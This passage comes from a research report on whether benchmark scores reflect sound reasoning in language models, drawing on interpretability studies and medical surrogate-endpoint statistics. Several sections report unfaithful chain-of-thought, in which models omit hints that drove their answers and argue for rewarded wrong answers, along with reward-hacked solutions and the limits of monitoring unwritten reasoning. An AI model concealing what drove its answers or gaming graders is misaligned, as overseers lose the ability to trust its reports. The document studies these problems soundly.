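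Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model had solved in code or words but failed in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from how the shared circuit is activated, not from a different circuit. That may be right, but the copying may have carried over a finished answer. The copied neurons came from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could already read the answer reliably from layer 19. Copying random neurons had almost no effect, which shows that the shared neurons matter but does not rule out this explanation.

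A slightly longer problem can expose a limited method. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found that GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, handled sums of two numbers well but reached at most 12% accuracy on problems with three, such as 75 + 16 − 48. They decoded the network's intermediate predictions layer by layer and found that in 62% of the three-number problems, no more than one of the numbers appeared as the top prediction. The network seems not to have combined enough of the problem to solve it. A benchmark of only two-number sums would not have revealed this limitation.

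Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, also adds by its own method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate the model using *features*, units that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how the features affect one another, then tested their hypotheses on the original model. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, and another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. Together these give 95.

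No school teaches this method, but that doesn't make it unsound. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so if an estimate is off by less than five, the nearest such number is always the correct sum. The method is sound for all two-digit sums only if its estimates are always that close.

### Sound and faulty parts in one network

A network can contain a reliable method and still give wrong answers. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to finish a line of Python with the right number of closing brackets, from one to four. Every model was perfect on one and two brackets, but most did badly on three and four, and all the GPT-2 models scored 0% on four.

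Rai and colleagues worked out which answer each attention head and neuron favoured on its own. Of CodeLlama-7b's 1,024 attention heads, 27 reached at least 70% accuracy on one version of the task, six on two versions, and one on all four. That head was right almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. It attended mainly to relevant information, the name of the first function whose bracket was still open. The full model did worse than this head because many other components promoted the wrong number of brackets.

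The researchers then multiplied the output of the most reliable components by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Accuracy on the bracket task rose from 0% to around 100% in some models, without harming their general coding ability. The same technique improved arithmetic performance by up to about 20%. The models that had scored 0% evidently already contained most of what they needed. So a model can also score 100% with many faulty components, if the reliable ones outweigh them on the items tested.

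Rai and colleagues use a weaker definition of "sound" than this report does, calling a mechanism sound if it is at least 70% accurate on two or more versions of the task. Their test also stops at four brackets, so a head that recognised four familiar patterns would score as well as one that tracked nesting to any depth. The experiment supports the claim that accuracy depends on the balance among components more strongly than it supports the claim that any one component reasons soundly.

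Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mixture when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step. But the model also used a shortcut alongside the two-step route, and we can't tell from the answer "Austin" how much each contributed.

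### Different internals behind the same output

Two networks can also get the same results by different methods that are both sound. The standard example is modular addition, or clock arithmetic. Researchers have found two algorithms, the "clock" and the "pizza", in small networks trained only on this task. Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers $a$ and $b$ on a circle at angles $ka$ and $kb$, where $k$ is a constant.

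The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get a point at angle $k(a+b)$. The pizza algorithm takes the average of the points instead, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out:

$$\frac{(\cos ka, \sin ka) + (\cos kb, \sin kb)}{2} = \cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The average lies inside the circle, in a direction that depends on half of $a+b$, and the network then doubles the angle. The score for each candidate answer $c$ is

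$$\text{clock: } \cos k(a+b-c) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos k(a+b-c)$$

Both scores are highest when $c$ is the right answer. The pizza's extra factor shrinks the gap between that score and the others when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, the average of 3 and 9 is the centre, and so is the average of 4 and 10, although the sums differ. Networks use several values of $k$ at once, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) suggests that networks may learn the pizza rather than the clock because the pizza needs only absolute values, which common network layers compute easily, whereas the clock needs multiplication.

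A benchmark score could not distinguish these networks, but assessing soundness does not require distinguishing them. The networks may also differ less than they appear to. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that in both kinds of network, each cluster of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the clusters together single out the answer. On that description, both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

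*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a more troubling case. Kumar and colleagues used networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour, so a finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved networks through open-ended search. They trained others to draw the same skull using stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors.

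The networks produced matching pictures but had different internal structures. Each neuron's activity also forms a picture, so the researchers could see how a network built up its output. The evolved network had something close to one component for each aspect of the skull. The conventionally trained networks split single aspects across disconnected pieces and mixed separate aspects together, which Kumar and colleagues call a "fractured entangled representation". When the researchers varied the connection strengths, the evolved network's picture changed in far more meaningful ways than those of the conventionally trained networks.

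No test of these networks' outputs could reveal the difference, because the outputs already cover every input. Under the definition of soundness used here, the difference does not matter while the task stays fixed, but it could once a developer trains the network further or uses it for something new. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that their findings extend to large models, but their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single image.

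They mention knowing how to add as an example of a concept that training might split into separate pieces for separate contexts. The evidence on language models partly contradicts this. Naganna and colleagues found many of the same neurons active in three formats. Lindsey and colleagues found that the Claude feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

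### Written steps that do not drive the answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95 for 36 + 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the computation they traced did not contain this procedure. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and learned to add by a separate process. The model's unfaithful explanation does not make its addition unsound.

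A model's written steps may not match the computation that produced its answer. Anthropic reports that when a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps did match its computation, and features for the square root of 64 were active. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, because the researchers' method captures only a fraction of what the network computes.

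Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter*, tried to measure how much an answer depends on the written steps. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, prompts with written reasoning, and replaced the activations at the reasoning words with activations from a version without it. Let $\Delta_{cot}$ be the resulting fall in the log-probability of the reference answer, and $\Delta_{ctrl}$ the fall when they altered the same number of randomly chosen words elsewhere. The influence of the written reasoning is

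$$CMI = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{cot} - \Delta_{ctrl})}{\Delta_{cot} + \Delta_{ctrl}}$$

An influence score of 0 means that changing the reasoning affected the answer no more than changing other words did. Four of the eight prompts in the main table scored 0, including both factual questions, and none of the three arithmetic problems scored above 0.13. Two logic problems scored 0.37 and 0.56. The model got the problem with the 0.56 score wrong, so written steps can evidently influence an answer without making it correct.

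Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that answers frequently bypass the reasoning, but eight prompts are weak evidence for that. The averages also hide variation between layers, since on two of the arithmetic problems the influence reached its maximum of 1 in some layers. The model gave every reference answer a probability below one in 200,000, even where the model's own answer is marked correct in the table. The experiment therefore measured changes in the probability of text that the model was very unlikely to write. The result is at most a reason to run the test on larger models.

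Experiments with hints give stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

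Training Claude to rely more on written reasoning in hard mathematics and coding problems made it mention the hint more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings they admitted using the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

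Leaked answers and giveaway wording in ordinary benchmarks can cue a model toward an answer, much as a professor's note would. When the cue points to the right answer, the score rises, and the model's written reasoning may present a plausible argument without mentioning the cue.

### Evidence of structured computation

Some networks do work through a problem the way their answers suggest. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2-type network from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. Each problem describes how quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, depend on one another, and asks for one of them. Because the researchers generated all the training data, they could make sure that no test problem shared a solution template with any training problem. The harder set has at least 90 trillion templates, far too many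 for a network with about 100 million parameters to memorise.

The network solved 99% of new problems of the kind it had trained on. After training on problems with no more than 21 operations, it also solved most problems that needed 28 to 32, though accuracy fell to about 80% on the hardest. Its solutions rarely included unnecessary steps, so it needed some way of determining in advance which quantities were needed.

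Ye and colleagues used probes to show that, before the network wrote its first step, its activations already indicated which quantities the solution needed. The probes were usually more than 95% accurate. They were far less accurate on an untrained network, so they had not simply learned the task themselves.

The probes' mistakes also make it likely that the network uses the information the probes detect. Ye and colleagues made a harder test by changing which quantity each problem asked for. On the longest of these problems, a probe judged correctly whether a quantity was needed 92% of the time, but it was correct only 24% of the time for the unneeded quantities that the network calculated anyway. The network therefore tended to take unnecessary steps where its activations had represented them as necessary. Ye and colleagues did not alter the activations to test whether the network uses this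 information, and they decline to claim that the result applies directly to models like GPT-4.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that tiny networks of the same general type as large language models, trained from scratch, learned a mathematically sound way to add numbers with many digits, including the carries. So unsound addition is not built into the design of these networks, but only 7% of the 180 large language models in the paper's survey could add reliably. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to language models producing digits from left to right, while carries run from right to left.

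Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced two medical answers that would score equally well on a test. In one case, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. Features for pregnancy and blood pressure had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt never named, and the preeclampsia features led to the answer. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead asked about decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented.

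In the other case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model proposed asking about chest pain. That is an excellent question because it helps distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome. But the model's features for coronary syndrome were only weakly linked to the man's symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses.

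The newest evidence is broader. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a "workspace" in Claude, a set of internal representations that resembles what neuroscientists call consciously accessible information, which people can report, control and use for deliberate reasoning. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reports that this workspace is small compared with the automatic computation beneath it. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) locates it in a band of intermediate layers. In a collection of outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an openly available model.

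A workspace of this kind would let a model hold an intermediate result, such as "Texas", and use it in the next step, but the model could use it in the same way when its reasoning is unsound. The finding makes sound internal reasoning more plausible in large models, but someone would still have to trace how the model reached a given answer to see whether it had reasoned soundly.

### What carries over to frontier models

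None of these studies estimates how often the strongest current models reach right answers through unsound computation, and their cases are not a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they publish the successes. If the tools work best on tidy computations, the published cases will make models' computations look tidier than they are. Other researchers chose tasks on which they expected trouble, which biases the evidence the other way.

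The effect of model size is also unclear. Nikankin and colleagues found rules of thumb in a model with 70 billion parameters as well as in smaller ones, so a moderate increase in size did not remove them. But Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did, which suggests that larger models may reuse one representation where smaller models have several.

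A bigger obstacle is that most of the arithmetic studies concern answers that a network gives immediately, while frontier models usually write at length before answering and may run code. A model that estimates 36 + 59 in its activations can write out the carries for a longer sum, and those steps become part of the computation. So a long solution can be sound even if the model's arithmetic in a single forward pass is not. But the model still produces each written step with the same kind of pass, so a faulty rule can affect any step.

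For now, there is little basis for assuming that a right answer to a hard question is better evidence of sound reasoning than a right answer to an easy one. The hint experiments are the most relevant of the negative results because they involve larger models that do reason in writing. Anthropic points out that the questions were too easy to require written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model might be unable to leave out what decided its answer. That is plausible, and the tiny bypass study offers some support, since written reasoning influenced answers more on some logic problems than on factual questions. But in Anthropic's own results, models mentioned the hint less often on harder questions, and Ren and colleagues found far more hacked solutions on contest and frontier problems than on textbook ones.

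## How well interpretability measures the true endpoint

The ACCORD investigators could count the deaths in each group, even though they never found out why more patients died under intensive treatment. Researchers can't count sound computations directly, so to tell whether GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 reason equally soundly, they would have to rely on inferences from the networks' activations, using probes, circuits and similar tools that sometimes give wrong results.

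The main weakness of the comparison with medicine is the lack of an established *reference standard* for sound reasoning. In medicine, researchers check a surrogate against such a standard, which is the best available measurement of the true endpoint. Interpretability is the natural candidate for sound reasoning, but an interpretability result may itself be a surrogate. If so, a close match between benchmark scores and interpretability results would show only that one surrogate predicts another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

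### Several circuits for one behaviour

Research on circuits has mostly assumed that a model does each task in one way, which a good enough search will find. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model's main task was to continue sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right name is Mary.

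They treated the network as about 32,500 connections between components, and searched for a small set, called a circuit, that could do the task with all the other connections switched off. Then they searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

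Chen and colleagues explain this with an argument about sums. To a first approximation, each connection $e$ adds some amount $c_e$ to the network's preference for the right name over the wrong one, so a circuit $C$ answers correctly whenever

$$\sum_{e \in C} c_e > 0$$

There are astronomically many ways to choose a thousand connections from 32,500, and a great many of them will have a positive total.

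The penalty made the two circuits differ, but searches without it also found different circuits when they started from different random points. Across 20 such searches, 6,560 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 20 appeared in every circuit. Other search methods were unstable too. One produced different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it tested the attention heads, and another did so when they changed only the names in the prompts.

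Their evidence that the circuits have no common core is less convincing. Even with the penalty, 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits. Twenty random selections of the same size would share none, so these connections probably matter. Three of them alone were enough for 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of the three from the full network made almost no difference, but removing any two cut its accuracy from 100% to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52%, about chance, and new searches that excluded the three connections found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They found good circuits without the three only after splitting the task in two by the order of the names.

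Searches also found more similar circuits when the circuits had to reproduce more of the model's behavior. With a method called Edge Pruning, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their connections when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Some of the disagreement between searches may therefore come from requiring circuits to reproduce too little of that behavior.

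Chen and colleagues still regard circuits as meaningful and causally relevant, but see each as one valid account among many. This seriously limits their use as evidence of soundness. Testing a circuit with the rest of the network switched off shows what that part can do, but the model always runs with all its parts active. If one circuit uses the relevant information and another takes a shortcut, finding the sound one doesn't show that the model reasons soundly.

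### Circuits that leave out the errors

If a circuit explains how a model chooses its answers, it should make the same mistakes as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) applied this test to the same task with names. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of the paper's 100,000 prompts. The best-known circuit for the task, which other researchers had worked out by hand, consists of 26 attention heads. When the output of each head outside the circuit was replaced with an average, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit answered the rest of those prompts correctly.

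Because the model's errors are so rare, the circuit's overall agreement with it was almost 99%, and that figure alone would have hidden the problem. Circuits found by automated searches reproduced between 11% and 42% of the errors. The one that reached 42% kept about a fifth of the network's connections.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-made circuit had left out. They added the outputs of further heads at 63 positions and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors. It reproduced 75.1% of the errors, compared with 14.2% for the hand-made circuit, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

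Some of the missing influence came from the object in the sentence. In a prompt where someone "gave a bone to" another person, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the word "bone" with information from "snack". Such substitutions restored the right name in 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced.

The hand-made circuit describes a sensible method, which is to notice the repeated name and choose the other one. The network also responds to the object, which has no bearing on who receives it. The circuit omitted this response, so it made the model look sounder than it is. The effect was small in this case, since the model was wrong less than 1% of the time. But a bias in this direction is a problem for a reference standard, because it would hide the kind of fault the standard is supposed to detect.

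The gap did not appear on every task. On a task about documenting Python functions, one automatically discovered circuit reproduced 69% of the model's errors and 66% of its correct answers. On multiple-choice science questions, part of the gap arose because the model tends to choose wrong answers by narrow margins, so a small disturbance can change them. Several gaps shrank when Zhang and colleagues compared wrong answers with correct answers chosen by similar margins, but the gaps on the task with names persisted. The researchers recommend treating exact reproduction of errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

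### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Outside researchers cannot run these tests on most leading models because they have no access to the activations. They could instead study an open model and assume that the closed one works the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well that assumption holds for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

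One of their tests used yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. For a prompt $x$, they recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes", then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}), \qquad \Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i)$$

Across pairs of models, one model's predictions $\ell$ accounted for a median of 72% of the variation in the other's. For the effects of deleting sentences, $\Delta\ell_i$, the median was 45%, and for deleting single words it was 17%. Two models can evidently make similar predictions while relying on different parts of the text.

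Models agree more on predictions than on the effects of deletions partly because questions with different answers were pooled. Any two competent models will lean towards "yes" when the answer is yes and "no" when it is no, which raises their agreement on predictions. Among questions whose answer was yes, agreement was 50% on predictions and 43% on deletion effects. Among the others, it was 41% and 43%. Repeated measurements of the deletion effects agreed at 91% or better, so noise does not explain why different models agree so much less on them.

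Chlenski and colleagues also compared models' attention, meaning how strongly a model draws on each part of the text. Attention was similar across open models, with a median agreement of 90%, but it accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in which deletions mattered. Finding similar internal measurements across models is therefore poor evidence that those measurements capture what drives the models' answers.

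An open model can sometimes show which parts of a prompt influence a closed model. When one sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B correctly identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o in 82% of cases, compared with 63% for a simple method based on word overlap. On other prompts, Qwen's accuracy was 47%. These tests show only which parts of the input matter, not what a network does with them. Outsiders cannot run them on the Claude and GPT-5 families, because users have no access to the probabilities the tests need.

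### Assessments from within the field

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could reveal faulty reasoning behind correct answers, provided that its claims meet three scientific standards. An experiment must be able to prove the claim wrong, repeated analyses must find the same mechanism, and the claim must predict something new. They rate four families of methods:

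| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a few active features at a time | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which must base their answers on concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The ratings are judgements, not measurements. The four families do not include circuits, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that circuits would be hard to reproduce.

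Lee and colleagues give an example of an ambiguous finding. Suppose every doctor in a translation model's training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to "doctor" and makes the translation masculine might represent the profession, in which case the model is using a stereotype, or it might represent that the person is male. Researchers could not tell which from examples like the training data, so they would have to test sentences in which the doctor is a woman or the man is not a doctor.

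Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained a small network to follow chains of relations between entities. Probes could weakly detect the answer to a question before the network could give it. Lam-Muir wanted to track this signal through training, but this turned out to be impossible because the measurement covered only questions the network could not yet answer. Questions left the pool as the network learned them, so any change in the signal could have come from the change in questions. A similar problem arises when comparing the proportion of correct answers that are sound across models, because different models answer different questions correctly.

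Interpretability tools are still changing. The evidence for a "workspace" in Claude relied partly on the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy data from some positions in the text corrupted the lens's readings. They describe a new version that mostly discards that data, filters out spurious words, and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

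Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts it could interpret. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Methods that translate internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic uses them for monitoring, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

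Besides difficulty, Lindsey cites two reasons for Anthropic's change, a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and a concern that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. That makes tools for reading activations more necessary, but even a laboratory with full access to its own models does not yet have a dependable reference standard for soundness.

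### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An imperfect measurement can still be useful if we know how often it errs. Suppose a judge decides which solutions are hacked. Let $\pi$ be the true share of hacked solutions, $Se$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of hacked solutions it flags) and $Sp$ its specificity (the share of clean solutions it passes). The judge flags some solutions correctly and others by mistake, so the observed rate is

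$$p = Se\,\pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

Rearranging gives the true rate:

$$\pi = \frac{p - (1 - Sp)}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the study by Ren and colleagues, the judging panel flagged 63 of the 103 solutions that experts had classed as hacked, a sensitivity of 61.2%. It also flagged 32 of the 190 clean ones, or 16.8%. In total it flagged 32.4% of these solutions, and the corrected rate is

$$\pi = \frac{0.324 - 0.168}{0.612 + 0.832 - 1} \approx 0.35$$

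This necessarily matches the experts' figure of 35.2%, because the error rates come from the same solutions. The match confirms the algebra but does not test whether the correction works elsewhere.

The formula clearly fails on the easy textbook problems, where it converts the panel's 2.2% flag rate into a true rate of −33%. With a false-alarm rate of 16.8%, the panel would have flagged about 100 of the 603 easy solutions even if every one had been clean, but it flagged about 13. Its false-alarm rate on easy problems must therefore be far lower than on the solutions the experts labelled.

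Part of the reason is probably that the labelled set favoured solutions an earlier judge had flagged, so it over-represented clean solutions that look suspicious. It also over-represented hacked solutions that are easy to spot, so the panel may catch fewer than 61% of hacks in ordinary use. Doctors have the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test on unusually clear-cut patients and then use it on everyone else.

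Ren and colleagues describe all their hack rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed 40 hacked solutions and raised only 32 false alarms. But that balance depends on how common hacking is. The observed rate is too low only if missed hacks outnumber false alarms:

$$(1 - Se)\,\pi > (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

With the error rates from the labelled solutions, this requires $\pi$ to be above about 30%. Where hacking is rarer, the same judge would overstate how often it occurs. For example, if none of the easy solutions involved hacking, even 2.2% would be too high.

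The correction also gives a negative rate for Kimi-K3, since the panel flagged only 12.3% of its solutions. The experts labelled only solutions written by the three models on the panel. Flagging one of those solutions took two votes out of two, while flagging one of Kimi-K3's took two out of three. Ren and colleagues therefore measured error rates under a stricter voting rule than the one they applied to most of the models.

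They tried another correction, based on the share of flagged solutions that the experts confirmed as hacked (63%) and the share of unflagged solutions that the experts considered hacked (21%). Both figures come from the earlier judge. For the three panel models, this correction raised the estimated rate of hacking in physics from about 13% to 22%. It would also give about 22% on the easy problems, which is hard to believe. Those are textbook exercises that the models almost always answered correctly in mathematics and usually answered correctly in the other subjects.

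The expert labels also contain errors. Only one expert labeled each solution, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. About 3% of the problems were defective, with a wrong reference answer or conditions that no answer could satisfy.

### A judge that errs more on one model

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, the observed difference between them is the true difference multiplied by $Se + Sp - 1$. That factor is 0.44 for the error rates above, so real differences would look less than half as large, but the models would stay in the right order.

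Unequal errors can reverse the order. Schultzberg gives an example about the quality of a product's outputs, and the same arithmetic applies to soundness. Suppose 63% of an old model's solutions are sound and 65% of a new model's, a true gain of 2.0 points. The judge passes 90% of the old model's sound solutions but only 87% of the new model's, and it wrongly passes 5% of unsound solutions from either. The rates it reports are

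$$\text{old: } 0.90 \times 63 + 0.05 \times 37 = 58.55\%$$
$$\text{new: } 0.87 \times 65 + 0.05 \times 35 = 58.30\%$$

The 2.0-point improvement appears as a 0.25-point loss. Adding test items would make this figure more precise but would not correct it.

Language models tend to favour their own writing, which is one known cause of unequal errors. Training can also change how a model presents its work. If a new version does more of its reasoning internally, as Lindsey describes, someone who judges only the written steps may give it a lower score for leaving out steps that it did carry out.

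An error of this kind could also explain the difference between GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3, but it would have to be large. Suppose each model had really hacked 25% of its correct answers. The panel could still have reported 21% for GPT-5.5 and 11% for Kimi-K3 if it had caught 20 percentage points more of GPT-5.5's hacks and wrongly flagged 7 points more of its clean solutions. Those gaps seem large for a difference in writing style, but they are possible, since the panel's sensitivity varied by 32 points between mathematics and chemistry.

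Schultzberg recommends having people label solutions from both models to estimate how much the judge's accuracy differs between them, or at least to put an upper bound on the difference. Estimating a three-point difference in sensitivity with a standard error of one point would take about 2,000 solutions from each model that experts had labelled sound. Ren and colleagues had 300 labelled solutions in all, none from GPT-5.5 or Kimi-K3.

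### Partial remedies

Researchers can measure an interpretability tool's errors by testing it on networks whose mechanisms are already known. For example, they can use a program called Tracr to build a network that carries out a chosen procedure, then check whether the tool recovers that procedure. Chen and colleagues object that researchers who use such tests assume there is only one right answer. Their objection is strongest when researchers score a tool by the exact connections it finds.

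A less demanding test of soundness would check only whether analysts can tell sound methods from shortcuts. Researchers could plant sound methods in some networks and shortcuts in others, match the networks' benchmark scores, and have analysts classify the networks without knowing which is which. The results would provide the sensitivity and specificity needed for the correction. This design is the present report's own proposal. Its obvious weakness is that error rates measured on small, purpose-built networks may not hold for large trained ones, just as the panel's error rates did not hold for easy problems.

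Agreement between methods is also evidence, if the methods tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two tools each wrongly approve 20% of unsound models. If their errors are independent, both will approve only 4% of those models, but if they make the same errors, both will approve 20%. Ren and colleagues' judges probably share some errors, because Gemini and Claude agreed on 92.5% of solutions in one sample, while the Gemini judge agreed with the experts on only 72% in another. A circuit analysis and a test with altered problems would make a better pair, because they have less in common.

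The most promising remedy is to predict failures before testing for them, which Lee and colleagues regard as the strongest form of evaluation. An analyst who believes a model relies on a shortcut would list problems where the shortcut should fail and record the wrong answers they expect before anyone runs the model on those problems. Other researchers can then score the predictions without knowing anything about activations. The predictions should count as evidence for the analysis only if they are more accurate than those of someone who has seen only the model's earlier answers.

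Even then, different mechanisms can predict the same failures, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, so the predictions need to be specific enough to distinguish the mechanisms. The method is also better at exposing unsound reasoning than at confirming sound reasoning, because a sound model should not fail systematically anywhere in the stated range, and no finite set of problems can establish that.

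## Whether score gains predict gains in soundness

Predicting a model's failures can only test a claim about that model, but a developer choosing between training methods needs to know whether methods that raise the benchmark score also tend to make reasoning sounder. Finding out takes many comparisons, and medical statisticians have worked out how to analyse them.

### Comparing effects across trials

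Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that, under mild assumptions, one can multiply any variable a treatment affects by a constant so that, in a single trial, the treatment's average effect on it equals the effect on the outcome. This would be true even of hair colour if the treatment changed it. The constant is informative only if it also makes the two effects match in other trials.

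The standard method for checking this comes from Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. In its simplest form it has two stages:

1. In each trial $i$, estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, $\alpha_i$, and its effect on the true endpoint, $\beta_i$.
2. Plot one point per trial and measure how well $\alpha_i$ predicts $\beta_i$.

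The *trial-level R-squared* is the share of the variation in effects on the true endpoint that effects on the surrogate account for:

$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha_i)\,\operatorname{Var}(\beta_i)}$$

The *individual-level association*, $R^2_{\text{indiv}}$, is the squared correlation between the surrogate and the true endpoint among patients, adjusted for trial and treatment. For a benchmark, it would describe whether the items a model answers correctly tend to be the ones it solves soundly. The trial-level association would describe whether changes that raise the score also raise soundness.

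Buyse and colleagues applied the method to four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. The surrogate was the time until the disease progressed or the patient died, and the true endpoint was survival. Four trials were too few for the analysis, so they split the two larger ones by treatment centre, which gave 50 units. R-squared was 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level.

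They also used the two larger trials to predict the results of the smaller ones. In one smaller trial, adding a third drug lengthened the typical time to progression by about 28%. The model predicted 19% longer survival, and the observed increase was 15%. The close match is encouraging, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no benefit.

Visual acuity was a weaker surrogate. In the macular degeneration trial that had seemed to satisfy Prentice's criterion, R-squared was 0.69 at the trial level, across 36 centres, and 0.48 at the individual level. Buyse and colleagues concluded that the six-month change in acuity was not a reliable surrogate for the one-year change. A significance test on the same trial had been inconclusive.

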